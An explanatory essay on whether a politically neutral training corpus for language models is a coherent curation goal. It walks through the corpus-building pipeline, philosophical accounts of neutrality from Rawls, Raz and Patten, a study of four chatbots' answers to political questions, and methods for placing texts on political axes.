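# Whether a politically neutral training corpus is a coherent goal for data curation

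## What a training corpus is and what neutrality could mean

A training corpus is the collection of text from which a language model learns. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the corpus. What it writes about taxes, abortion or immigration therefore depends in large part on what people have written about them and which of those writings its builders kept. Tests of large commercial models have mostly found left-leaning answers. Critics on several sides want corpora that favour nobody, and a 2025 US order made ideological neutrality a condition for the language models that federal agencies buy. But "neutral" can describe several things here, and how a corpus is made determines which of them a curator (the person who chooses the text) can achieve.

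### How builders make a corpus

A current language model first learns from trillions of tokens of text in a long stage called pretraining. Later, shorter stages, called post-training, shape how it answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, reports 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text for Beam. Most companies keep the text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers for nearly every step.

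The work starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it reaches. Many builders use the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, the archive covers only part of the web, and most of its pages are in English. Common Crawl's crawler prioritizes addresses near the core of the web's link network, so obscure sites are less likely to be included. It also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which crawlers may access the site.

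Political content can shift even at this stage, because some kinds of site refuse crawlers more often than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 58.0% of the outlets rated neutral blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Using ratings from the same organisation, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A site that blocks OpenAI may still admit Common Crawl, so these figures do not measure how much text is missing from a corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the text in the 2020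 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The share from highly factual outlets fell by 41%, while the share from hyperpartisan right outlets rose by 29% and the share from hyperpartisan left outlets by 19%. The web itself changed over those five years, so refusals may explain only part of this shift.

The next step is filtering, which Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They used a blocklist, a list of words or websites whose presence removes a document, to take out pages with banned words in their addresses. It was meant to catch spam and adult content, and it removed less than 1% of the pool. Cruder rules removed far more. Limits on length removed 40% of the pool, limits on symbols 22%, and a rule against internal repetition 13%. A small classifier then discarded documents it did not identify as English, leaving about 38.7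 billion.

None of those rules mentions politics, but such rules can still have political effects. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch collection, warns that a language filter may score dialect as "less Dutch" and be more likely to drop it. If dialect speakers in some region also vote differently from their neighbours, the filter removes more of the text that reflects their politics. Other filters are political by design. For the multilingual model in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the builders sorted their Russian-language text into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war and LGBT topics because, they said, Russian state media flood the web with propaganda.

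Removing duplicates cut the Olmo pool from 38.7 to 9.7 billion documents. The team deleted exact copies first, then near-identical documents (keeping the most recently crawled version), then long passages that recurred across documents. This changes how much weight a view gets from repetition. Two hundred newspaper reprints of a press-agency report shrink to one document, but two hundred blog posts that express the same opinion in different words all remain.

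Builders then score the remaining text for quality. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pretraining text. In practice, a builder picks a reference set of good text and trains a classifier to recognise similar text. For Olmo 3, the reference set consisted of question-and-answer text and conversations with chatbots, so a page scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewording a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score on an "educational" classifier enough to get it into the corpus. Such a filter probably favours think-tank briefings over transcribed rally speeches, whichever party they belong to. *AboutMe* (2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to examine whose pages ten quality and English-language filters remove.

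The builder then sets mixing weights, which fix how much of each kind of text goes into training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics, trained many small models on different mixtures, measured each on test questions, and calculated which mixture should score best. That mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, they ranked pages by quality, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the best up to seven times. Because the mixture was chosen using tests on question answering, mathematics and code, the share of political text is a by-product of those tests. The lean of that text may also change, because some political writing falls under "Religion", "Crime and Law" and "Finance and Business", which have their own weights, and it need not lean the same way as writing under "Politics".

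The final mix included 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty that the crawls had delivered. They supply 76% of its tokens, and academic PDFs, code and mathematical text make up nearly all the rest. After the main training run on this mix, the team trained the model on 100 billion selected tokens in a shorter phase it calls midtraining. The team labels more than half of these tokens synthetic, meaning that the text comes largely from other language models, so any slant in those models can enter the corpus at this stage. The team then used another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to train the model to handle long documents.

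Many builders do not repeat this work. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combined four public collections into a corpus of roughly 450 billion tokens, about 80% of it web text. It relied on the quality filters that the collections' creators had applied and added three simple ones. One curator's idea of good text can therefore determine what goes into corpora that other people build years later.

The available evidence suggests that these choices have a moderate effect on the politics of a corpus. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled four pretraining sets that different teams had curated in different ways. All four leaned left, and their positions on eight policy issues pointed in broadly the same direction, though some positions, for example on foreign and economic policy, differed in strength. The comparison cannot show the effect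 of a deliberately political filter or, because all four sets are mainly in English, of a different choice of languages.

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, followed by preference training, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Many builders add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. Ceron and colleagues list 4.05 terabytes of pretraining data for Olmo 3, against 3 gigabytes for fine-tuning and 810 megabytes for preference training. Yet in experiments with Llama and Qwen models, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that fine-tuning generally establishes the values a model expresses and that later preference training rarely changes them. A few thousand political examples would be a negligible share of the pretraining text, but in the fine-tuning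 data they could shape the model's political leanings. Curators who balance only the pretraining text therefore miss the data that is easiest to tilt.

### Three things people call neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It applies this definition to a single answer, to all the answers of one system, and to all the models in use taken together. All three concern what models produce, but a complaint about training data may instead concern the make-up of the corpus or how the curator assembled it.

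Neutrality can describe a corpus, the procedure used to build it, or the answers of a model trained on it, and one can be neutral when another is not. A curator may apply the same length limit to every page, without considering politics, and end up with a corpus that leans heavily to one side. Another may balance a corpus through a political procedure, deleting articles from the larger camp until both sides have equal numbers. A model pretrained on lopsided text may still give even-handed answers because its post-training taught it to present both cases or decline the question.

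Political philosophers draw a similar distinction for the state. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls separated neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and argued that no one could satisfy all three together. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions always influence the social climate. Rawls had governments and schools in mind, but his distinction explains why the two sides in disputes over training data are often discussing different kinds of neutrality. A critic who says a corpus leans left is objecting to an effect, while a builder who replies that politics played no part in the filtering is describing an aim, and both can be right. Fisher and colleagues add that outsiders can never fully discern an intention and that consequences are hard to foresee. A corpus has an advantage over a government policy here, because its builder can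 publish the filtering rules and anyone with access to the text can count what those rules let through.

### Four targets and a test for them

A curation target is a stated condition that a corpus must meet to count as well composed. Four of them compete for the name of neutrality:

- Viewpoint balance gives opposing views equal weight in the corpus.
- Population representativeness matches the distribution of views in a stated population.
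- Source-reliability weighting keeps or repeats more text from sources with good ratings for accuracy, and less from the rest.
- Procedural neutrality applies rules adopted for non-political reasons to all text alike and accepts whatever ratio results.

A builder may also decline to adopt any of these. Ceron and colleagues think ideological neutrality may be unachievable, so they ask only that builders document the composition of their data. This leaves open what the corpus should contain.

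A target is coherent if there is a definite answer to whether a corpus meets it, a curator can achieve it, and its defenders can justify it without already favouring one political side.

Two curators could apply the rule "represent all views fairly" in good faith to the same documents and disagree about whether the corpus meets it. A usable target has to specify the political axis (the dimension, such as economic left to right, along which texts are placed), the midpoint that counts as neutral, and the unit to count, whether documents, tokens or sources.

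Whether a curator can meet a target depends partly on what people have written. Repetition can make up for a shortage, but only so far: Ettinger and colleagues avoid using any domain more than about four to seven times, because a model learns little from further copies. After that, the curator can balance two camps only by discarding text from the larger one. Losing text is a serious drawback, but it makes a target unworkable only if too little is left to train on. A target also fails if it sets two requirements that no single corpus can meet at once.

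The hardest requirement to satisfy is an impartial justification, meaning reasons that people on either side could accept before they know which side the target will help. The Russian-language filter in *TildeOpen LLM* does not meet it. The filter clearly includes or excludes every document, and the builders applied it, but their case for it starts from a judgement about one party to a political conflict. That judgement may be correct, and a builder may have excellent reasons to act on it, but the result cannot be called neutral between the parties.

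### An example corpus

A hypothetical corpus helps show where the four targets differ. Suppose it contains 60,000 political documents, and everyone agrees that 36,000 are left-leaning and 24,000 are right-leaning, a left-to-right ratio of 1.5.

| Example corpus (invented figures) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All political documents | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Issue: economy | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Issue: social questions | 24,000 | 8,000 |
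| Source: highly rated for accuracy | 24,000 | 9,000 |
| Source: poorly rated for accuracy | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| Adults in the country (a further 20% lean neither way) | 38% | 42% |

The table sorts the same 60,000 documents in two ways, by issue and by source. The left is ahead overall, on social questions, and among highly rated sources. The right is ahead on the economy, among poorly rated sources, and, by a few points, among the country's adults.

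## The argument that no audit can be neutral, and the replies

An auditor who reports that the example corpus has a left-to-right ratio of 1.5 has already decided what counts as left, what counts as right and which documents to include. A common objection starts from those decisions and ends with the claim that no audit of a corpus can be neutral. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. An audit needs a political axis, a midpoint on that axis, and a rule for which views count.
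2. Each of these has several defensible settings.
3. Different settings give different verdicts on the same corpus.
4. Choosing among the defensible settings is itself a political judgement.
5. A verdict that depends on a political judgement is not neutral.
6. So no audit is neutral.

Premise 1 follows from what measuring is, since counting left-leaning documents requires saying what they are left of. Premise 3 is empirical, and anyone with the corpus can test it. It holds for the example corpus, where the ratio is 0.75 on the economy and 3 on social questions. An auditor who moved the midpoint far enough to relabel the 6,000 mildest left-leaning documents as right-leaning would also find 30,000 documents on each side. Premise 2 is partly empirical, since it claims that auditors use different settings, but whether those settings are all defensible is a question about values. Premises 4 and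 5 are purely philosophical. Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion does not follow without it, because a person can make a political judgement about how to measure and still measure both sides the same way.

### Rawls and Raz on neutrality

The philosophical premises come from the debate over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good (their views of what makes a life worth living). Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality in this debate in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A procedure is neutral if one can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (an overall view of what is right and good) over another. It is neutral in effect if its policies make people no more likely to adopt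 one doctrine than another, or if it compensates when they do. Rawls thought that his theory of justice had neutrality of aim but lacked the other two.

Later defenders of neutrality mostly stopped arguing for neutral effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* observes that proponents of state neutrality generally mention neutral consequences only to set the idea aside. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, sees no feasible way to make laws neutral in their effects and applies neutrality to their justification instead. On that view, a law is neutral if its defenders can support it by interests that all citizens share, such as security, health and basic liberties.

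"No audit is neutral" can mean several things. An auditor who has to draw on political values to choose an axis lacks neutrality of procedure but can still have neutrality of aim, provided that nobody picked the axis to help a side. Premise 5 is therefore true if it refers to neutrality of procedure, but not if it refers to neutrality of aim.

Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, criticizes both intentions and effects as tests of neutrality. Legislators might establish the majority's church because they expect it to make the state look more legitimate, while having no opinion on whether its teachings are true. Their intention passes the test, yet the state plainly favors one religion. Almost no policy passes a test of effects, because almost every policy helps some ways of life more than others. Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, under which policies must accommodate rival conceptions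 of the good equally, regardless of how well each then does. A town that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players alike, even if too few people want to play cricket to make up a game. For a corpus, treatment corresponds to the filtering rules and effects to the documents that remain.

Joseph Raz set a stricter standard for neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz calls people neutral in the primary sense only if they help or hinder the parties equally and do so because the effect is equal. Equal effects without that reason are "by-product neutrality". A corpus that happened to be politically balanced after spam filtering would be neutral only in this secondary sense.

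Raz also separated neutrality from fairness, using an example from Alan Montefiore. Two children quarrel, and each asks their father for support. If he stays out of it or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Either way the father is neutral, and the younger child may reasonably call that unfair. A political camp that publishes little is in much the same position as the younger child when a curator treats all text alike.

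Fisher and colleagues base their proposals on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". On Iwasa's reading, however, Raz argues that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it, because there are always rival baselines for judging it and no rational grounds for preferring one. Raz's example is Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia but might have been able to supply a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Staying out looks neutral, but if withholding help counts as hindering, it hurts the side with the shortage. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring states' rational expectations about outside supplies settle which baseline applies. Iwasa answers that such expectations vary with people's assumptions. The two readings of Raz are compatible if neutrality comes in degrees once someone has fixed a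 baseline, but there are no rational grounds for choosing that baseline over its rivals.

Iwasa adds a numerical argument. If two citizens want a good in amounts of −4 and 6, a state that supplies 1 is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three, and with many citizens the chance of finding one is almost zero. The state could get closer to neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from the three wishes. But this is closer only if the distances are compared as ratios, since the largest difference between them is 10, up from 5 when the state supplies 1. The argument is sound if neutrality means equal distance from every person. An audit that compares the amount of text on either side of a point uses a weaker definition, because the two sides can be equal in size regardless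 of the number of people or views.

### Why Fisher and colleagues call neutrality impossible

Fisher and colleagues applied this philosophy to language models at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that it is impossible to avoid taking some kind of position on any political topic. In their view, being neutral means affirming values such as tolerance and civility, moderate views are political positions too, and doing nothing favours whoever is already stronger. They also argue on technical grounds that people produce and select the training data, often with unintended biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion because its answers are partly random.

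The technical points rule out perfect neutrality, but similar points would rule out perfection in most engineering goals. The point about moderates is a good objection to treating the centre as neutral, but it doesn't apply to another idea of neutrality. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, holds that a neutral text takes no position, not even the moderate one, and presents every competing view as sympathetically as it can. A corpus could come close to that by including each camp's own best writing. Sanger also wants each view to get an equitable amount of space, "whatever that might be", and deciding what is equitable is most of the problem for a curator.

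Fisher and colleagues also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. They cite several reasons for it, including respect for people's autonomy, the difficulty of knowing which view is best, and the example of other institutions that serve the public, such as universities and the media. But they also note that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, that some may see enforced neutrality as censorship, that American companies have free-speech rights, and that a model which presents every viewpoint may overwhelm its readers. Their most important objection for curation is that the quality of information may differ between political camps. If it does, a curator who insists on equal amounts may have to let in more misinformation. The curator of the example corpus would face this trade-off, because the left is well ahead among its highly rated sources.

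### Approximations, and a test of four models

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality cannot be achieved, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. They compare the approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control each leaves to the user.

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users go without information they may need |
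| One answer | Avoidance | The model offers a related fact instead of an answer | The fact may confuse, or look like an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable", and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slant can still do harm |
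| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike | No personalisation |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users' existing biases may harden |
| One system | System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | Users who know of a bias may still absorb it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases coexist | Contradictory answers, and room for unsafe systems |

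A model cannot have both uniform and reflective neutrality, because the first requires it to ignore who is asking and the second requires it to adapt to them. A developer trying to approximate neutrality therefore still has to choose between the two, which gives some support to premise 2. The formal definition of neutrality through diversity also has a gap. It requires the variance of the systems' answers to exceed some threshold, but variance does not depend on where the answers are centred, so a market of mildly, strongly and extremely left-leaning models could pass.

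None of the eight is a rule for composing a corpus, though system transparency comes closest. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that would report a system's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social ideology or attitudes to the establishment, and list likely sources of bias, including the training data. They suggest separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open what the label should contain and who should decide, so the questions about settings in premise 1 also apply to the label.

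To see which approximations models already used, they put US-centred questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3. They decided in advance that questions about voting and universal rights called for a direct answer, highly harmful questions for a refusal, and political opinion questions for reasonable pluralism or a labelled slant. The opinion set had 150 questions, each phrased 20 ways, which made 3,000 prompts. It also included 6,000 more prompts in which the user first stated a left-leaning or right-leaning view.

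GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' preferences. It presented several reasonable views on 99.3% of the political opinion questions and refused every harmful question. Claude was the most cautious, while Llama answered 30% of the harmful questions and R1 answered 83%. On political opinions, R1 took a side without labelling it in 20.8% of responses and Llama in 8.1%. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these results can't be used to judge current ones. The grading was also rough. GPT-4o labelled the responses, including its own, and when two people checked 15 outputs per question set, the agreement rate was 75%. That is enough to distinguish 99% from 80%, but differences of a few points mean little.

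The test also illustrates the problem it investigates. Fisher and colleagues, who call their preferred responses subjective, took the questions on universal rights from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that the answers needed no balancing. Claude gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of these questions, which they counted as a departure from the desired answer. But the Declaration includes rights to social security and to an adequate standard of living. Many American conservatives and libertarians dispute that the state owes anyone these things, and they may see Claude's response as the neutral one.

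### Contestable choices and clear cases

According to premise 4, every choice among defensible settings is political. Patten's account offers a good reply, that neutrality can be a "downstream" value, which people may adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. That reason is partial to Sweden, but the policy is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, an auditor might choose the economic axis because a tax agency will use the model. Someone else could contest the choice, but the reason for it favours neither the left nor the right. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that these forms rest on values such as tolerance.

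A rough check for partisanship is whether the auditor would have chosen the same settings if the figures for left and right were swapped. An auditor who reports only the social questions in the example corpus because their ratio of 3 is alarming fails this check. An audit can pass and still be unfair, as Patten's case of the state church suggests. For example, an auditor who leaves out all documents in a minority language to save money has no partisan aim, but the audit still ignores that minority's politics.

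The reply to premise 3 is that it is true of some corpora and false of others. A second corpus might have 58,000 left-leaning documents and 2,000 right-leaning ones, divided 20,000 to 1,500 on the economy and 38,000 to 500 on social questions. Left-leaning documents would then outnumber right-leaning ones by 29 to 1 overall, about 13 to 1 on the economy and 76 to 1 on social questions. To reach balance by moving the midpoint, an auditor would have to relabel 28,000 documents, nearly half of the left-leaning ones. An eccentric rule about which views count might make this corpus come out balanced, but premise 2 covers only defensible settings. "Neutral" is a vague word, like "tall", but vague words can still have clear applications.

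Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* recommends starting with easy cases when reasoning about state neutrality. It begins with a government that gives Jews and Christians equal freedom and does not rule on whether Jesus was divine, then works toward harder cases. Critics of neutrality often start with the hardest case, such as whether a neutral state must tolerate Nazis, and infer from the difficulty of drawing limits that the whole ideal fails. Starting with easy cases also rescues part of what Fisher and colleagues want from Raz. Even if nothing ranks the baselines, a corpus that is closer to even than another on every defensible baseline is more neutral. The critics are right about the many pairs of corpora that have no such clear ordering.

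### Neutral between whom, and about what

Much of the argument's force comes from reading "neutral" as "neutral towards everyone about everything". Raz's definition is narrower because it concerns only the parties to a conflict. *Defending Neutrality* counts a law as neutral between two people when it fits both their perspectives, and gives the example of a ban on pork, which is neutral between Jews and Muslims because both religions forbid eating it. The ban is not neutral towards a Christian pig farmer, but it is still neutral between Jews and Muslims. Similarly, an auditor can confirm or refute a claim that a corpus is even between two named parties on income tax, whatever the corpus contains about abortion.

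Raz's distinction between narrow and comprehensive neutrality helps show what an audit of political documents leaves out. Narrow neutrality covers only what the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons, while comprehensive neutrality covers everything that bears on the conflict, including food. Raz thought that neutrality by the state would have to be comprehensive, because people pursue their idea of the good throughout their lives. Sadurski disagreed, arguing that people can often confine a dispute to one matter, such as obscene literature. An audit of political documents is narrow because it excludes the novels, history textbooks and sermons from which a model may also learn something about politics.

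Naming the parties has a drawback too, because any list leaves somebody out. Iwasa objects to Sadurski that a state which gives a would-be priest the chance to follow his vocation is not neutral towards those who want an atheist community. An auditor can make a corpus look balanced by naming two parties that happen to be balanced in it. Readers of the audit can at least see the list and complain about who is missing.

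### The regress, and why referees survive it

If the auditor's choices need a justification, someone has to judge whether that justification is neutral, and then someone has to judge whether that judgment is neutral. Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, held that there is "no neutral justification for neutral political justification", because any defence of neutrality sides with one conception of politics against others, such as theocracy.

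Perry may well be right about that, but a regress that disqualified audits would also disqualify courts and referees. Football's offside rule favors some styles of play, and nobody could defend it from premises that every conceivable player would accept. A referee can still apply it equally to both teams, and spectators can tell such a referee from one who has taken a bribe. Stulberg (2012) argues similarly in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* that justice requires professional mediators to be neutral, and that they can be. The marriage therapist in *Defending Neutrality* has probably taken a side in private but sets that opinion aside to do the job.

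The comparison with referees is imperfect because a referee does not write the rulebook, and both teams accept it before the match. An auditor of a corpus often chooses the axis, the midpoint and the admissible views, and may look at the data first. Wolters Kluwer's *Reflections On Neutrality*, a blog post about mediation, distinguishes "actual" neutrality, which concerns whether mediators' own views prevent them from running a fair process, from "accepted" neutrality, which concerns whether the parties see them as neutral enough. An auditor could earn some accepted neutrality by getting people from opposing camps to agree on the settings before anyone runs the count. The audit, like the courts, would still lack a justification that is neutral at every level, so it would not satisfy a philosopher who requires one.

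### Meaningless or incomplete

The argument's conclusion has a strong and a weak version. The strong version holds that a neutral corpus is a meaningless goal, so a curator can neither succeed nor fail at it. The weak version holds that the goal is incomplete until someone states the axis, the midpoint and the rule for which views count.

*Neutrality* (2021), an article in the journal Philosophical Topics, comes close to the strong version. It argues against neutrality as an ideal for debate and sketches a theory of meaning that need not assume that a neutral space for exchanging reasons is coherent. But it is about whether people can speak neutrally. Even if every document in a corpus is partisan, an auditor can still compare how many there are on each side. The encyclopedia-style entry *Neutrality, Political* fits the weak version better. It calls the principle of neutrality indeterminate,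 for example about whether it demands neutral reasons or equal impact, and says that the answer must reflect the deeper values behind the principle.

Premises 1 to 3 support only the weak version. They make the verdict relative to settings, but a relative verdict can still be meaningful, just as "60 kilometres an hour relative to the road" is. The strong version also requires showing that nobody ever has a good reason to prefer one setting to another, and that defensible settings never agree. In the point about baselines that Iwasa reports, Raz asserts the first claim without proving it for corpora. The corpus with 58,000 left-leaning documents is a counterexample to the second.

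Premise 4 holds in a weaker form. Stating the settings gives a definite verdict, which is one of the three things a coherent target needs, but it does not provide an impartial justification. People on the losing side may have sound reasons to reject the axis or the midpoint, and they can raise those reasons only if the auditor has published the settings.

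## Choosing the political axes

In the example corpus, the ratio is 0.75 for economic documents and 3.0 for documents on social questions, so two auditors who each looked at only one of these groups would report opposite tilts. The pooled ratio of 1.5 does not settle their disagreement, because it depends on how many documents of each kind the corpus contains. An auditor who gave the economic documents seven-ninths of the weight would find the same corpus exactly even.

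Political scientists met this problem decades ago, when they tried to place parties, legislators and voters. Auditors of text have mostly borrowed their solutions.

### A single left-to-right line

The simplest way to place people on a left-right axis is to ask them where they stand. According to GESIS, a German social science institute, Germans have placed themselves on a ten-point left-right scale in the ALLBUS survey since 1980. An eleven-point scale would have a midpoint, which attracts people who don't know what "left" and "right" mean. Experts can place parties in the same way, and classifiers can place documents. Ceron and colleagues used language models to classify each text as left, right or neutral, while acknowledging that a single axis simplifies politics.

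Positions on a left-right scale depend on what the people or models assigning them understand by "left" and "right". PoliSciData's *Left and Right Mean Different Things* summarises a study in which Paul Bauer and colleagues asked survey respondents what the words meant to them, because differing associations could make their scores hard to compare. Researchers can use the scale in almost any country or decade, but a score of 3 in one place may not mean the same as a 3 in another.

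Averaging over issues can also make strongly opinionated documents look neutral. Suppose an auditor scores each document from −1 (left) to +1 (right) on economics and on social questions, then takes the mean. A libertarian essay that calls for abolishing income tax and legalising all drugs scores +1 on economics and −1 on social questions, so its average is zero and the auditor counts it as neutral. An essay in favour of generous state pensions and a ban on abortion scores −1 and +1, which also averages to zero. Both essays get the same score as a factual summary of the tax code.

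Adding 6,000 such libertarian essays to the example corpus shows how much the average can miss:

| Left-to-right ratio | Example corpus | With 6,000 libertarian essays |
|---|---|---|
| One averaged line | 36,000 / 24,000 = 1.5 | 36,000 / 24,000 = 1.5 |
| Economy | 12,000 / 16,000 = 0.75 | 12,000 / 22,000 = 0.55 |
| Social questions | 24,000 / 8,000 = 3.0 | 30,000 / 8,000 = 3.75 |

The corpus is now more lopsided on both subjects, but the averaged ratio has not moved.

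### An economic and a social axis

Using two axes distinguishes libertarians from centrists, whom a single left-right axis can place at the same point. The best-known pair comes from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties on scales from 0 to 10 and the organisers average their answers. The codebook, *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020), defines the economic left as wanting government to play an active role in the economy and the economic right as wanting it to play a reduced one. The other axis, GAL-TAN, runs from "green, alternative, libertarian" to "traditional, authoritarian, nationalist". The codebook defines parties at the GAL end as favouring wider personal freedoms, such as abortion rights, divorce and same-sex marriage, and parties at the TAN end as wanting government to be a firm moral authority.

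Despite the name, that definition mentions neither the environment nor nationalism, and the survey has separate questions on both. Two auditors who claim to use GAL-TAN could therefore disagree about whether an article on wind farms belongs on that axis.

Researchers who test language models often use the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that also has two axes. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), it has 62 statements in six domains, including five on religion and six on sex, and converts the answers into an economic score and a libertarian-authoritarian score. Each score is still an average, so using two axes reduces the problem of opposing views cancelling out but doesn't remove it.

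Economic left-right positions compare well across countries. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) used three invented parties that experts in Europe, the Americas, Australia and Israel had placed from the same descriptions. Only eight of the 735 experts put them in the wrong order, though US experts placed the middle party, which "advocates welfare policies within a market economy", noticeably further left than others did. The researchers used such differences to correct the scores of 434 real parties in 48 countries, and the corrected scores correlated with the raw ones at 0.992. Experts therefore largely agree on which party is to the left of which, but less on where the centre lies. The invented parties tested only the economic axis, so the result doesn't show whether GAL-TAN positions are also comparable across countries.

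Over time, the two axes have missed some of what divides European parties. In *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) report how 609 experts placed 279 parties. Radical right parties resemble one another on immigration and European integration but have diverged on economics, where France's Rassemblement National is vaguely centre-left and Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD are on the right. Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht combines far-left economics with far-right cultural positions. An auditor who labels a text economically right-wing because it opposes immigration will often be wrong.

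### Scales estimated from votes

DW-NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, places members of the US Congress without anyone first defining left and right. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman explain the model behind it in *NOMINATE and American Political History*. Each legislator has a most preferred outcome, called an ideal point, and usually votes for whichever option is closer to it. A legislator who wants a defence budget of $300 billion will very probably choose that over $200 billion, but is about equally likely to choose $299 billion or $301 billion. The algorithm estimates the positions that best explain the recorded votes. It uses every recorded vote except those in which the minority was smaller than 2.5%.

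Voteview's *About the project* explains that legislators who are close together on the resulting map have similar voting records. Researchers interpret the dimensions afterwards. The first has usually run from liberal to conservative. The second has captured divisions within the parties, at various times over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle. Southern Democrats in the 1930s, for example, supported the New Deal's economic programme but voted against anti-lynching laws, so placing them accurately takes both dimensions.

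Votes are harder to fake than opinions, but *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* points out that the scores probably reflect pressure from parties and constituents as well as ideology. Voting records also leave out proposals that never reach the floor. DW-NOMINATE allows comparisons across many decades of Congress, but it is hard to extend to other countries because their legislators vote on different bills. Where party discipline is strict, a map based on votes may mainly separate the government from the opposition.

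Even so, votes and expert judgements can agree closely. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used party votes on motions in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain to predict Chapel Hill scores. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the two axes, even for parties that were not used to fit the model. This is good evidence that both methods measure something real about parties. But a blog post has no voting record, so an auditor who uses either scale has to assume that a text that sounds like a party shares its position.

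### Coded party programmes

The Manifesto Project starts from text, so it most closely resembles a corpus audit. Its dataset covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries since 1945. Human coders assign each statement in a party's election programme to a policy category. Däubler and Benoit's *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content* describes the project's standard index, RILE, which treats 13 of 56 categories as left, 13 as right and 30 as neither. The score is the percentage of right-wing statements minus the percentage of left-wing ones.

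Under this formula, a party's score can move toward zero without any change in its policies. A programme of 100 statements, 30 of them right-wing and 10 left-wing, scores +20. If the party adds 100 neutral statements about railways, its score falls to +10. A corpus audit that divides by all documents, including neutral ones, would have the same problem.

Some of the choices in the fixed lists are also doubtful. RILE counts support for political authority and for the constitution as right-wing, and support for more education as left-wing, but none of the three fitted its assigned side when Däubler and Benoit estimated each category's role from the data. RILE also omits environmental protection and multiculturalism, which a modern reader would expect to find. Däubler and Benoit's own scale, which uses all 56 categories, correlated with expert placements at 0.81 in Western democracies, compared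 with 0.67 for RILE.

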